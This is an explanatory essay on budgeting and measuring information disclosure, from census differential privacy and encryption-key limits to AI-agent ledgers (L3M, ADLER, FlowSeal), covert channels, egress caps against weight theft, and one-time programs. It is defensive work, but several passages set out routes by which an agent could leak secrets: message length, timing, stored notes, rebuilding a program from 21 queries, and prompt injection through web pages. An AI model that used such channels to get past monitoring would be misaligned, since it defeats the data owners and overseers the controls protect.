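The bureau published exact state populations, because they determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. It also published exact counts of the housing units in each block and of occupied institutions by type, such as prisons and nursing homes. Under differential privacy, an exact figure has an infinite privacy loss, and *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* leaves these figures out of its accounting of privacy loss. In *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File*, Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues (2023) point out that anyone who knows which block a person lives in, and sees that it has no nursing home, can conclude that the person does not live in one.

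The bureau also benefited from the rule that reusing published answers does not count against the budget. Cumings-Menon and colleagues required the later tables to agree with the redistricting file, which fixed many totals without using more of the budget.

One charge even went down after publication. The Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (2024) reports that a better proof had halved the charge for a set of detailed tables, from a ρ of 19.776 to 9.888. The published numbers stayed the same. (These values of ρ are not comparable with the epsilons above. With δ at one in ten billion, the formula for Gaussian noise converts them to epsilons of about 62 and 40.)

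The National Academies supported the aim of protecting people from modern data-matching methods, but found that the system had delayed publication, led to large cuts in the available data and reduced the quality of some of it.

In 2026 the government abandoned the method. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding random noise to their statistical products. The agencies must prefer coarsening (publishing less detail) and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that data already published will not change, that the yearly American Community Survey will switch fully to the new policy by 2029, and that test data for the 2030 census should appear in mid-2027.

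MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson as saying that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's statistics. In the same report, John Abowd, a former chief scientist at the Census Bureau, predicted that the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign and lose a great deal of detail.

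A coarse count has the advantage of being exact for the group it covers. But an exact count has no finite ε, so the bureau can no longer add up ε across its tables. If one table gives the number of residents aged 20 to 29 and another gives the number aged 20 to 30, subtraction reveals how many are exactly 30, just as it revealed the salary of employee 1234. The bureau will need another way to check what its tables reveal together.

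### Types that count uses

A programmer can work out some of these charges before a program runs. Attaching a number to the exclamation mark of linear logic limits how often a proof may use the premise, so that ![3]A permits three uses. The copying rule then becomes

![m+n]A ⊢ ![m]A ⊗ ![n]A.

A permission for ten uses can be split into six and four, but not into ten and ten. The conservation rule therefore applies to the permissions, even though anyone could copy the information.

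Jason Reed and Benjamin Pierce built a programming language called Fuzz on this idea, which they described in *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (2010). The number in a Fuzz type measures how strongly a change in the input can affect the output. The program x + x gets the number 2, because changing x by 1 changes the result by 2. A program that counts patients gets the number 1, because one record changes the count by at most 1. Adding noise has the type

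![ε]ℝ ⊸ ○ℝ,

where ⊸ leads from the input to the output and ○ marks a random result. If a program makes ten noisy counts at 0.1 each, the type checker adds the charges and assigns the database the number 1.0. Reed and Pierce proved that every program with such a type is differentially private with that ε, so the gate knows the charge before the program reads a single record.

The checker sometimes overcharges. For example, it assigns x − x the number 2 because x appears twice, even though the result is always zero. It also examines only one program at a time. Somebody still has to record each program's charge in a ledger and prevent programs written in other languages from accessing the data.

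### Encryption keys

An encryption key is another piece of information that does not change with use. Cryptographers nevertheless limit how much data one key may encrypt, because every message gives an eavesdropper slightly more encrypted text to analyze.

TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects much of the traffic on the web, limits how much data a connection may encrypt with one key. Under its 2018 standard, RFC 8446, the limit for the common cipher AES-GCM is about 24 million full-size records, or roughly 390 gigabytes. This keeps the attacker's advantage, a measure of how much better than chance an attack can do, to about 2^−57, or one in 10^17. Software should switch to a new key before reaching the limit.

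The attacker's advantage grows roughly with the square of the traffic. Encrypting ten times the limit with one key makes the advantage about 100 times as large, while spreading the same traffic over ten keys makes the total only about ten times as large. Changing keys therefore removes most of the accumulated risk. A hospital cannot do the same, because it cannot replace its patients' medical histories.

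RFC 9001, a 2021 standard for the QUIC protocol, requires a sender to count the packets it encrypts with each key. A sender using AES-GCM must stop using a key after 2^23 packets, about 8.4 million. The receiver must also count the packets that fail a forgery check, since each could be an attack, and close the connection if there are more than 2^52.

These counts work because each key has only one sender. If an administrator copied the key to a second server, each server could send up to the limit because neither would count the other's traffic. With AES-GCM, the two servers might also reuse message numbers that must never repeat, which is a much more serious failure. The limit does not protect against a thief who has the key.

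### Test sets

Researchers who build predictive models set aside some data, called a test set or holdout, to check whether a model works on cases it has not seen. Each check leaves the data intact. But if researchers use the result to decide what to try next, their models gradually fit chance patterns in the test set, and the scores become higher than the models would get on new data.

Dwork and five colleagues demonstrated this in *The Reusable Holdout* (*Science*, 2015). They created 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could predict the labels better than a coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label strongly enough and in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a simple model. The model appeared to be 63 percent accurate on the test set, although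 its true accuracy was 50 percent.

Chance alone explains the result. About 5 percent of random attributes pass this check, or some 500 out of 10,000. The analyst selected each one because it fits the test labels slightly, and together these 500 slight fits produce a convincing score.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, lets the analyst query the test set only through a program, which computes each answer on both the training set and the test set. If the two answers are close, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test answer with noise added and deducts from the budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout gave accuracy estimates close to the true 50 percent.

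An analyst can ask a very large number of questions this way, as long as few of them expose a difference between the sets. Counting every question equally would end access to the test set much sooner than necessary. The method works only if the analyst has no other access to the test set.

### When a use budget works

Patient records, encryption keys and test sets are all non-rival, yet each has a budget that makes sense.

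| | Patient records | Encryption key | Test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A use | An answer computed from the records | An encrypted message | A question that exposes a difference |
| The growing harm | Someone learns about one patient | An attack succeeds | A score misleads |
| Growth with use | In proportion, or more slowly with better accounting | Roughly with the square of the traffic | With the number of charged answers |
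| At the cap | Stop answering | Change the key | Collect new data |

In each case the budget counts a harm that accumulates, and a theorem relates the count to the harm. Every use also has to go through a gate, or the ledger's total will be too low. Those the budget is meant to restrain must not have a copy outside the gate, because they could use it without limit.

Even then, the budget is worthwhile only if the noisy answers are still useful. Differential privacy works well when the analyst wants to know about a group and the secret concerns one member, but not when the analyst needs the secret itself. Suppose an agent asks for the four-digit code of a safe through a gate that keeps ε at 1 for any change to the code. The answer can raise its chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2.7 in 10,000. This protects the code well against a thief, but it also stops an agent that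 has a good reason to open the safe.

### Who should keep the ledger

Suppose ten analysts study the hospital's records, each with a separate ε budget of 1. If they share all their answers, the combined ε can reach 10, and the largest possible change in probability rises from a factor of 2.72 to a factor of about 22,000.

The hospital can prevent this by keeping one ledger for the records, with a total cap of 1 for all the analysts. The analysts can then share whatever they like, because the composition rule covers all the answers combined. Unlike a supervisor who caps how many times a group can open files, the hospital does not need to know which analysts cooperate or whether one person has opened three accounts.

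Under a shared cap, the analysts compete for answers, and one of them could use up all ten. The hospital can divide the budget in advance, giving each analyst 0.1, or let a scheduler such as PrivateKube handle competing requests. It can also save budget by publishing its answers. If all ten analysts want the same figure, publishing it once uses an ε of 0.1, while answering each analyst separately with fresh noise would use the whole budget.

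One hospital's ledger still doesn't include what other organisations release. If a patient attends two hospitals and each publishes statistics with a total ε of 1, the combined bound for that patient is 2, and neither ledger records it. To track the total, the hospitals would have to share their ledgers and know which patients they have in common.

### Knowledge and code inside an agent

General knowledge meets few of these conditions. An agent that knows how to sort a list can do it a thousand times, and the last use is no more harmful than the first, so there is no reason to count the uses. With dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for poison, each use can hurt more people, so a supervisor would have good reason to limit how often an agent applies it.

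Uses of the recipe are hard to count because the agent does not have to ask for it each time. Its knowledge is in the model's parameters or in its working text, and it can draw on either whenever it produces a word. Logs do not show which facts contributed to a given step. A supervisor can count steps, answers or orders for chemicals, but one step may depend on a thousand facts.

Code in a file has the same problem, because an agent can run its own copy any number of times unless a technical device limits the runs. A company can avoid this by keeping the program on its own server. The agent then sends inputs and receives outputs, and the server counts the calls.

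A cap on calls to a program on a server limits an agent only until it can rebuild the program from the answers. Suppose a pricing program multiplies each of 20 measurements by a secret weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. With exact answers to 21 well-chosen inputs, the agent can work out every weight and the constant, then calculate prices without calling the server. A cap of 1,000 calls would not limit its use of the formula. If the program instead looks up answers in a table of 10,000 unrelated numbers, each call reveals only one entry, so after 1,000 calls the agent still lacks 9,000 entries.

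## Counting what is disclosed

The pricing formula leaked through the server's answers, so its owner might do better to measure what the answers reveal than to count the calls. A supervisor can likewise measure the information in an agent's output and let the agent read without limit. If the agent can output only a single "yes" or "no", that output reveals at most 1 bit about the files, even if the agent has read every file in the company.

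In general, if S is a secret and O is the agent's output, then

I(S;O) ≤ H(O) ≤ log₂ N,

where N is the number of different outputs the agent could produce. The bound holds however cleverly the agent encodes the secret. It also limits guessing, since an output with 2^k possible values multiplies anyone's chance of guessing the secret by at most 2^k, just as an observation does. The difficulty is that O has to include everything an outsider can observe, and programs have many ways to be observed.

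### Confinement and hidden channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, such as one that calculates taxes, on private data. The confinement problem is to ensure that the program cannot pass the data on to the program's owner. The program could write a file that the owner collects later, or send the owner a message, but an operating system can block both fairly easily.

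The bill is harder to block because the owner has to see it. A program that may charge any amount from $0.00 to $10.23 can send 10 bits by choosing one of the 1,024 possible amounts. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating it would require the customer to determine the bill, for example from published prices.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" for a route that nobody designed to carry information at all. A program can alternate between heavy and light computing, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from changes in its own speed. Other activity makes this signal noisy, but a suitable code still gets the message through, though more slowly. Complete isolation would stop all such leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical. A less demanding option, for a customer who can accept some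 leakage, is to limit how much the covert channels can carry.

He also required that a confined program keep no memory between calls, since it could store data during one call and leak it in the next. Most AI agents keep notes, so a ledger that reset to zero with each task would miss such leaks.

The US Department of Defense later set numerical thresholds for covert channels in its criteria for secure computer systems. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes bandwidths above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It allows channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, and calls for systems to be able to log the use of any channel faster than 1 bit every ten seconds. Slow channels are allowed because reducing their bandwidth often slows the computer for all its users.

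These limits apply only to rates, so a slow leak still adds up. At 1 bit per second, a channel carries a 128-bit key in just over two minutes and 10.8 kilobytes in a day. A rate limit gives an administrator time to notice a leak, but only a cap on the total limits how much information can leak overall.

### A private agent and a public one

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. L3M is software from Amazon for running groups of agents. It is written in Lean, a programming language that also lets programmers prove theorems about their code. Each agent has a grant, which lists the folders and network addresses it may use, and a budget of calls to a language model.

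A parent agent lends part of its budget to its sub-agents. If the parent's limit is p, sub-agent i receives a limit of cᵢ, and the parent has p′ left, Eisenach and colleagues prove that

Σcᵢ + p′ ≤ p.

This is the same conservation rule, but proved for the running code instead of tested. The theorem covers one batch of loans. If sub-agents return unused calls and the parent lends them out again, someone would have to prove that the rule holds over the whole sequence. The theorem also does not limit how much information an agent reveals, since an agent can reveal a password in a single call.

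To limit disclosure, Eisenach and colleagues suggest dividing the work between two agents. The first can read a project's private source code but cannot access the network. The second can search for research papers online but cannot access the project. They communicate only by mail. For example, the first might ask for recent work on a training method, and the second would search and send back a summary.

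Let S be the source code, M all the mail the private agent sends, E everything the researcher sends to the outside world, and Z the information that is already public. If M always has a length of k bytes, then

I(S;E|Z) ≤ I(S;M|Z) ≤ 8k bits.

The first step is the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message cannot add information about where it came from. Even gigabytes of search queries from the researcher can reveal no more about the source code than the mail did. If the mail is 200 bytes, the limit is 1,600 bits, which is a tiny part of a large program but enough for twelve 128-bit keys. The limit therefore protects the program much better than it protects a password inside it.

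The mail must have a fixed length because its length can carry information. An agent allowed to write only the letter *a* can still send the number 137 by writing *a* 137 times. The timing and number of messages can carry information too, so the supervisor must either fix them or count them. L3M can give the two agents separate grants, but Eisenach and colleagues point out that this does not prove there are no other routes. L3M also does not yet enforce a limit on the mail.

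### Why L3M's design charges for reading

An appendix to *L3M* describes a more general ledger, which the software does not yet include. Each piece of data has a label for the kind of information it contains, such as payroll. For each kind K, the ledger keeps two running totals. The first, ingress[K], is the number of bytes of K that have entered the agent. The second, egress[K], is the number of bytes the agent has sent out while holding any information of kind K. Then

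leak(K) ≤ min(ingress[K], egress[K]).

An agent cannot leak more than it has sent or more than it has read. The second limit also follows from the data-processing inequality, because the agent's output depends on the payroll data only through what the agent read.

The ledger has to count payroll data against the budget when the model reads it, because no one can identify the data after that. The model then writes new text, and nothing in that text is labeled as payroll data. A salary may reappear as "slightly above average" or affect only the order of names in a list.

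For the same reason, the ledger adds the full length of each outgoing message to the egress total for every kind of information the agent holds. Suppose an agent reads 64 bytes of payroll data and 20,000 bytes of customer complaints, then sends a 300-byte message. The ledger adds 300 bytes to both totals. The agent could have leaked all 64 bytes of payroll data or 300 bytes of complaints, but not both, because the message was only 300 bytes long.

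A gate must add up both totals over all requests before comparing them. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of an agent that holds 64 private bytes and sends two requests of 50 bytes each. The totals are 64 and 100, so the leak is at most 64 bytes. A gate that checked only the largest request would record 50, which is too low because the second request can carry the remaining 14 bytes. A gate that applied the formula to each request and added the results would record 100, which is more than the 64 private bytes the agent holds.

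In a group of agents, each message carries the sender's labels to the receiver, so payroll data keeps its label when it passes through another agent. Because an agent can also store data in a file and read it back later, the ledger records the charge against a fingerprint of the file's contents. If the contents have changed, the ledger charges the file's full size as non-public information, as it does for any unlabelled source.

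Even a complete version would have gaps. If an email labelled as correspondence mentions a salary, the ledger counts the salary as correspondence, and it doesn't count a salary that the model learned in training at all. Short secrets are also a problem, because when an agent reads a 16-byte key, the formula allows a leak of 16 bytes, the entire key. To protect the key, the supervisor has to stop the agent from reading it or cap what the agent sends afterwards at well under 16 bytes.

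### Sending a choice

An agent can stay within so small a cap if it only has to choose from a list. In the appendix's version of the two-agent arrangement, the private agent sends a short request, and the public agent returns a menu of N options. The private agent replies with the number of its choice. That reply has N possible values, so it carries at most log₂ N bits, no matter how much private data the agent consulted. A choice among 256 suppliers takes one byte.

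The ledger must still count the original request. The public agent must also understand the menu without help, because a private agent that wrote the options could put secrets into them. The design counts any options the private agent writes as ordinary bytes.

The information disclosed by choices adds up, as it does for any other output. Each reply of yes, no or unclear discloses at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits, so 81 replies can disclose a 128-bit key.

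Eisenach and colleagues also use a three-word menu in the opposite direction. An agent that handles bug reports may have to consult web pages that anyone can edit, and these could contain instructions meant to take control of it. The agent therefore runs a program that shows the page to a temporary sub-agent with no files or network access, asks the sub-agent one question, and converts any reply other than yes or no to "unclear". A hostile page can still cause a wrong answer, but it has at most 1.58 bits of influence over the main agent per question if delays and failures reveal nothing more.

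### Leaks outside the answer

A byte count treats every byte of output as if it could contain a secret, although much of a typical answer would be the same whatever the private data contained. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts only the difference that the private data makes to the answer.

In one setup, a small model on a user's own device can read a private document, while a larger model in the cloud sees only a public version of the task, such as the user's question. The two write an answer together. In a common method, the small model drafts the next few words and the large one accepts or replaces them. Suppose the document is a bank statement, and the user wants to know if there is enough money to transfer $5,000. The small model drafts a reply that begins with "Yes" and gives the balance, $12,480. The large model has not seen the statement, so it replaces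 the draft with "It depends on your balance." The final answer reveals nothing about the balance, but the cloud company has already received it in the draft.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by hiding a random six-digit code in each document. In 48 sessions where the user asked for the code, this method never put it in the answer, but in five of them all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts.

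Their own system, ADLER, removes the drafts. The cloud model sends its most likely continuation and the probabilities of its top 64 candidates for each token. The device chooses every token itself. When its choice differs from the cloud's, it sends back the answer so far, and the cloud continues from there. The cloud receives only the public version and successive parts of the answer, so anyone who checks those two has checked the content of the whole exchange. Yuan and colleagues prove this for any cloud model, including a malicious one.

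### A charge for each token

The answer can still reveal private data, and a ledger on the device limits how much. For each token, let p be the probabilities based on the cloud's reply alone, and μ the probabilities that the device uses after reading the document. The charge in nats is

D = Σ μ ln(μ/p),

with the sum taken over all possible tokens. If the document makes no difference, μ equals p and the charge is zero.

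Suppose the cloud's probabilities for the first word are 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.8 for "It". The device's probabilities, which take the bank statement into account, are 0.9 and 0.1. Using them would take 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15 nats, from the budget. If only 0.5 nats remained, the device could raise the probability of "Yes" to at most about 0.66. With nothing left, it would have to use the cloud's probabilities for the rest of the answer.

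If the budget for an answer is β nats, the mutual information between the document and everything the cloud receives is at most β. A random six-digit code has ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, by the theorem, the cloud's chance of guessing the code is at most 0.34.

The chance of a correct guess can be that high, even though 4 nats is less than a third of the code's information, because the ledger limits an average. A message that states the right code about a third of the time and a random wrong code otherwise carries about 4 nats. If the message instead had only e⁴, or about 55, possible values, it could raise the chance to no more than 55 in a million. Keeping the chance at one in a thousand would require a budget of 0.006 nats, which leaves the answer almost no room to depend on the document.

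Budgets also add up across answers, as privacy losses do. If each answer has a budget of 4 nats, the cap on the probability of guessing the code rises from 34 percent with one answer to about 63 percent with two and about 89 percent with three. Four answers total 16 nats, more than the code contains, so the theorem no longer rules out guessing it with certainty. The device therefore needs one ledger for each document, covering every answer that draws on it.

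### What the budget costs in accuracy

Yuan and colleagues measured the loss from withholding information, using 300 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set. They hid every number from the cloud model, so it could reason about a problem but not calculate the result. The device models had 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and the cloud model had 7 billion.

| Method | Accuracy, 0.5 billion | Accuracy, 1.5 billion |
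| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud model alone, numbers hidden | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Device model alone | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| ADLER, budget of 16 nats | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Program written in the cloud, run on the device | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ADLER, no limit | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Whole problem sent to the cloud | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Without a limit, ADLER doubled the smaller model's accuracy. Counted disclosure averaged 72 nats per answer with the smaller model and 52 with the larger one. With a limit of 16 nats, both pairs of device and cloud models did far worse than the device model alone. The solutions state the actual numbers step by step, and once the budget runs out, the device has to follow a cloud model that has no access to them. In a separate run with the smaller model, a limit of 64 nats preserved about two-thirds of the gain.

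These charges are still far below what a byte count would give. The answers averaged almost 300 tokens, or roughly 1,200 bytes at four characters per token, which is more than 6,000 nats. ADLER's ledger charges much less because the cloud model could have predicted most of the text. But the ledger works only if the device controls the choice of every token and can see the cloud's probabilities, which many commercial services do not fully provide.

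In the fourth row of the table, the cloud model writes a program with blanks for the hidden numbers, and the device fills them in and runs it offline. This reveals nothing beyond the public version of the problem, so it uses none of the budget. For arithmetic, then, most of the benefit comes from dividing the work better between the cloud model and the device, and the last 0.14 to 0.16 of accuracy requires disclosing 52 to 72 nats per answer.

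A small budget covered more when the answers were short. On questions about private documents, the median charge was 10 nats even without a limit. In one such test, the cloud model alone scored 0.097, and a budget of 16 nats raised the score to 0.157, almost the same as with no limit. But the small model scored 0.150 by itself, so the user would have gained very little by involving the cloud.

ADLER does not cover timing. The device may take longer over some documents than others, and the cloud can measure the delay.

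### Labels that forbid a flow

Any budget above zero permits some leakage. Information-flow control instead tries to stop particular leaks completely. The software labels each piece of data and copies the label to anything an agent derives from it. A policy states where data with each label may go. If payroll data must stay inside the company, the software blocks every outgoing message with a payroll label, whatever its size.

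Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, compare nine kinds of privacy protection for AI agents. They find the weakest coverage for two risks that build up over time. The first is that several answers, each of which complies with the policy, reveal something in combination, as when two agents pool the two numbers that give a safe's code. The second is that someone gradually infers a private fact over a session. Of the nine protections, only information-flow control addresses both risks.

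They also explain why budgets have not filled this gap. The privacy losses from a series of statistical releases can be added up. But an agent may search a document, query a database, save a note and send a message, each with a different safeguard, and nobody yet knows how to combine those safeguards into one guarantee for the whole job.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that labels records by their source, so the agent does not have to judge what is sensitive. A program outside the language model then intercepts every attempt to write or share something. In tests with eight kinds of attack, agents using FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent of the protected items. They scored 72.4 percent on ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best of five other defenses.

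The remaining weakness is deciding what counts as the same information. A program can track a label exactly, but it cannot tell by a fixed rule whether a new sentence paraphrases a medical record. FlowSeal uses a language model to compare the two. Shim and colleagues keep this model away from the conversation, where an attacker could influence it, but it can still be wrong.

Strict labels also spread quickly. After an agent reads one line of payroll data, everything it writes might depend on that line, so a cautious policy would stop it from telling a supplier the delivery date. Some person or program must therefore have permission to remove labels, and each removal raises the question of how much information it releases.

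If nothing about a four-digit code may leave the lock that checks it, the lock cannot report that a guess was wrong, since that eliminates one of the 10,000 possibilities. Yet the result of a first guess reveals only about 0.0015 bits on average. A count can let the lock answer ten guesses and then stop it, which a yes-or-no rule on flows cannot do. Labels and counts work well together. In L3M's proposed ledger, the label identifies the kind of information and the count limits how much of it can get out.

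### When a limit on bytes is enough

A plain byte limit usually fails because the secret is shorter than an ordinary message. It works when the protected object is much larger than anything the agent has a reason to send. The weights of a large AI model are the clearest case.

The AI company Anthropic uses such limits. According to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, capping the rate of outbound network traffic makes the size of a model's weights an advantage for the defender, because stealing them would cause unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic's 2025 report on the same safeguards lists these caps among its measures against thieves other than governments. The company said it expected, over time, to reach a limit low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

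An agent that writes 100,000 tokens a day sends out only about 400 kilobytes. A daily cap a hundred times higher would leave plenty of room for ordinary work and still make stealing 1 terabyte of weights take 68 years, but it would not protect passwords.

A cap on outgoing data protects a large object only if a thief needs most of it, which is roughly true of a model's weights but not of a hospital's records. If each patient's record takes up 10 kilobytes, a cap of 400 kilobytes a day lets 40 records leave every day, and each of those patients has a separate complaint. The cap must also apply to the total across all routes and accounts. Even then, it does not stop people from copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, just as an agent could rebuild the pricing program from its outputs.

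### Onward copying

A disclosure ledger records what leaves the agent, but it cannot record what the recipients do next. Suppose an agent sends a customer a six-digit code, which is about 20 bits, and the customer posts it on a public website. The ledger still shows 20 bits even if a million people read the code.

The ledger counts the amount of information correctly because, by the data-processing inequality, none of those readers can learn more about the secret from the message than the message contained. But the harm often depends on how many people have the information, and the ledger does not limit that number. A supervisor who approves a release to one person should therefore consider everyone that person might tell.

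Eisenach and colleagues accept this limit for L3M. An agent allowed to read a key and publish files can publish the key in a file, after which the key is "out of L3M's hands". Lahjouji and Colaco found a similar problem inside the systems they surveyed, where no existing safeguard could withdraw data that an agent had already written to its memory or a search index.

US export rules also focus on the release. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national may be making an export even if both are in the United States, so it can need a license for an email or a factory tour. With some exceptions, the regulations do not cover technology or software that someone has already published without restricting further sharing. One reason for this exemption is free speech. Another is that once anyone can download a file, officials have no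 later transfer to license, as they would if one company were sharing it with ten engineers.

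## Making copies scarce, and making a system forget

Engineers have looked for ways to keep some control over information after its release. They can limit what a recipient may do with a file or how often a program runs, and in theory they can use quantum physics to prevent copying. But if an agent has already learned the information, someone has to remove it from the agent.

### Permissions that run out

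In older access-control systems, someone with permission to read a file can read it any number of times until an administrator revokes the permission. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) describes a framework in which using a permission can change it. The software keeps a record for each user, such as $10 of credit or the right to print twice, and updates it with use. The same mechanism can enforce the Chinese Wall policy, under which reading one bank's file changes what a consultant may read next.

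The timing of the update matters. Park and Sandhu give the example of a music library that charges $1 an hour. If customers pay afterwards, the library can add up their time as each track ends. But if a customer prepays $3 and the software checks the balance only at the start, the customer could play a ten-hour recording and end up $7 in debt, much as an agent can overrun its token budget in a single call. For prepaid credit, the software has to update the balance during play and stop the music when the credit runs out.

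A permission can also depend on time or place. For example, staff may be allowed to open a file only during business hours. Such a rule does not limit how much is read, so an agent with access for one hour can read as much as it is able to in that time.

In all these cases, only permission to use the content is scarce. If the library plays music from its own server, the server enforces the library's rules. If the customer has the file, a program on the customer's device has to enforce them, even against the device's owner. Park and Sandhu leave the design of that program to others and say that its trustworthiness is relative. Even a perfect program can't stop the customer from recording the sound as it plays.

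### Tokens that work once

A digital token, such as a voucher for one search of a paid database, is a string of bits, so its holder can try to spend it twice by sending it to two servers. A shared record prevents this double spending. Before a server accepts a token, it looks up the token's serial number in the record and marks the token as spent. If two requests arrive together, only one succeeds. A bank can keep this record, or many computers can keep copies and agree on the order of transactions, as in Bitcoin.

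The second copy of the token is identical to the first but can't be exchanged for anything. The scarce resource is the "unspent" entry in the record. This works because the token is worth only what the servers will give in exchange for it. If the holder exchanges it for a document, the servers can use the record to refuse a second download, but they can't stop the holder from copying the first.

### Programs that run once

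A shop that cannot connect to the record cannot check whether a token is already spent. *One-Time Programs*, a 2008 paper by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, proposed generating electronic coins with a program that can run only once. The user chooses one input, gets the result and learns nothing else about the program.

Software alone cannot limit how many times a user runs a program, because the user can copy the program before running it, then run a fresh copy on each new input. A counter inside the program does not help, since every copy starts with the counter at its original value.

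Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add a simple hardware device called a one-time memory. It contains two secret keys, labelled 0 and 1, and a single bit that records whether anyone has used the device. When the user requests one of the keys, the device checks that the bit is 0, changes it to 1 and releases that key. It returns an error for any later request. The device never accesses the other key, so an attacker who measures its power consumption or timing learns nothing about that key. The scheme assumes that nobody can reset the bit and that memory the device never accesses does not leak.

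To make a whole program run once, the seller combines these devices with the garbled circuit, a technique by the computer scientist Andrew Yao:

1. The seller converts the program into a circuit of simple logic gates, joined by wires that each carry one bit.
2. For every wire, the seller picks two random keys, one to represent 0 and the other to represent 1.
3. For every gate with two inputs, the seller encrypts a table with four rows, one for each combination of inputs. Opening a row takes the two matching input keys, and the row contains the correct key for the output wire.
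4. The seller puts each pair of keys for the program's input wires into its own one-time memory and gives the buyer the memories and the encrypted tables.

The buyer reads from each memory the key that matches one bit of the input. With one key per wire, the buyer can open exactly one row of each gate's table. That row contains a key for the next gate, and the buyer repeats this gate by gate to reach the final answer. At an AND gate, for example, the keys for inputs 1 and 0 open only the row that contains the key for output 0.

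Suppose the program checks a safe's four-digit code. Codes up to 9999 take 14 bits, so the buyer gets 14 memories. To try 7294, the buyer requests the keys for 01110001111110. To then try 7295, the buyer would need the other key from the last memory, but that memory now returns an error. Copying the tables doesn't help, because the buyer's keys only produce the first answer again.

In this version, a buyer can study the tables and the first few keys before choosing the remaining bits, and Yao's security guarantee does not cover inputs chosen that way. Goldwasser and colleagues fix this by adding a random bit to each memory. The device releases that bit with either key. Together these bits scramble the program's answer, so the buyer can't read it until every memory has been used.

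A buyer who gets k sets of memories and tables can run the program k times. Someone going on vacation could give an assistant enough one-time programs to sign the month's emails, with each program able to sign only a message dated that month. The memories are rival goods that the seller can count.

The drawback is that the encrypted circuit grows with the program's longest possible running time, because a loop that repeats a million times needs a million sets of gates. A shielded processor with a counter would allow a much smaller program, but the processor would have to do all the computing, and the protection would fail if its secret key leaked. Goldwasser and colleagues show that combining small programs with simple hardware would solve a central open problem in cryptography.

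Nobody seems to sell one-time memories. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, suggests that this is why one-time programs are not in use. It also describes an attempt to build them from hardware already in phones and cloud services. In *One-Time Programs made Practical*, Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2019) used the protected areas that modern processors reserve for sensitive code. In one version the protected area ensures that the program runs only once, and in the other it only replaces the one-time memories. Both versions need more complicated hardware than the original design.

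Even perfect hardware limits only the number of runs. A buyer with 21 runs of the pricing program can still work out its formula and use it forever.

### Quantum copy protection

Physics can make some information impossible to copy. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be 0, 1 or a blend of the two. In a 1970 manuscript, Stephen Wiesner proposed banknotes containing n particles of light, each serving as a qubit in one of four states: 0, 1, or one of two equal blends called + and −. One measurement distinguishes 0 from 1, and another distinguishes + from −. The wrong measurement gives a random result and destroys the original state. The bank knows which measurement to use on each particle, but a counterfeiter does not. The chance of turning one banknote into two that both pass the bank's test is at most (3/4)ⁿ, or about three in ten trillion for 100 particles.

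In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, Aaronson (2011) asked whether software could have the same protection. The vendor would sell a quantum state that lets its owner run a program on any input but not make a second working copy. To make the answers reliable, the vendor would supply many copies of the state together. An owner who could tolerate more errors might give half of the copies to a friend, which Aaronson compares to donating a kidney. Software would then be close to a rival good, because sharing it would leave the owner with less.

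The scheme can't protect a function that someone can learn from its inputs and outputs. A pirate can run the program on enough inputs to work out the function, then write an ordinary program for it. These runs barely damage the quantum state. If the program gives the right answer with probability 1 − ε, the pirate can restore the state after each run to within √ε of what it was before, on a scale where 0 means indistinguishable and 1 means completely different. With an error probability of one in a trillion, the 21 runs needed to learn the pricing formula would change the state by at most 21 millionths.

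If a pirate can learn to give a program's right answer on 95 percent of inputs, no copy protection can make pirated copies fail much more often than 5 percent of the time. Many useful programs can probably be learned this well, since one AI model can already be trained to imitate another from its answers.

Prior knowledge also helps the pirate. Aaronson notes that if the program is one of N known candidates, N − 1 well-chosen inputs are enough to identify it. An agent that has seen many pricing programs might narrow the possibilities to 50, and would then need at most 49 runs. A vendor who has tested a program against today's agents therefore cannot assume it will remain hard to learn.

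A program that checks a long password is a better candidate. It rejects almost every input, so trying it reveals almost nothing. The password has to be long because 10,000 tries are enough to learn a four-digit code. Aaronson proposed two ways to protect such programs, but could not base their security on a standard assumption.

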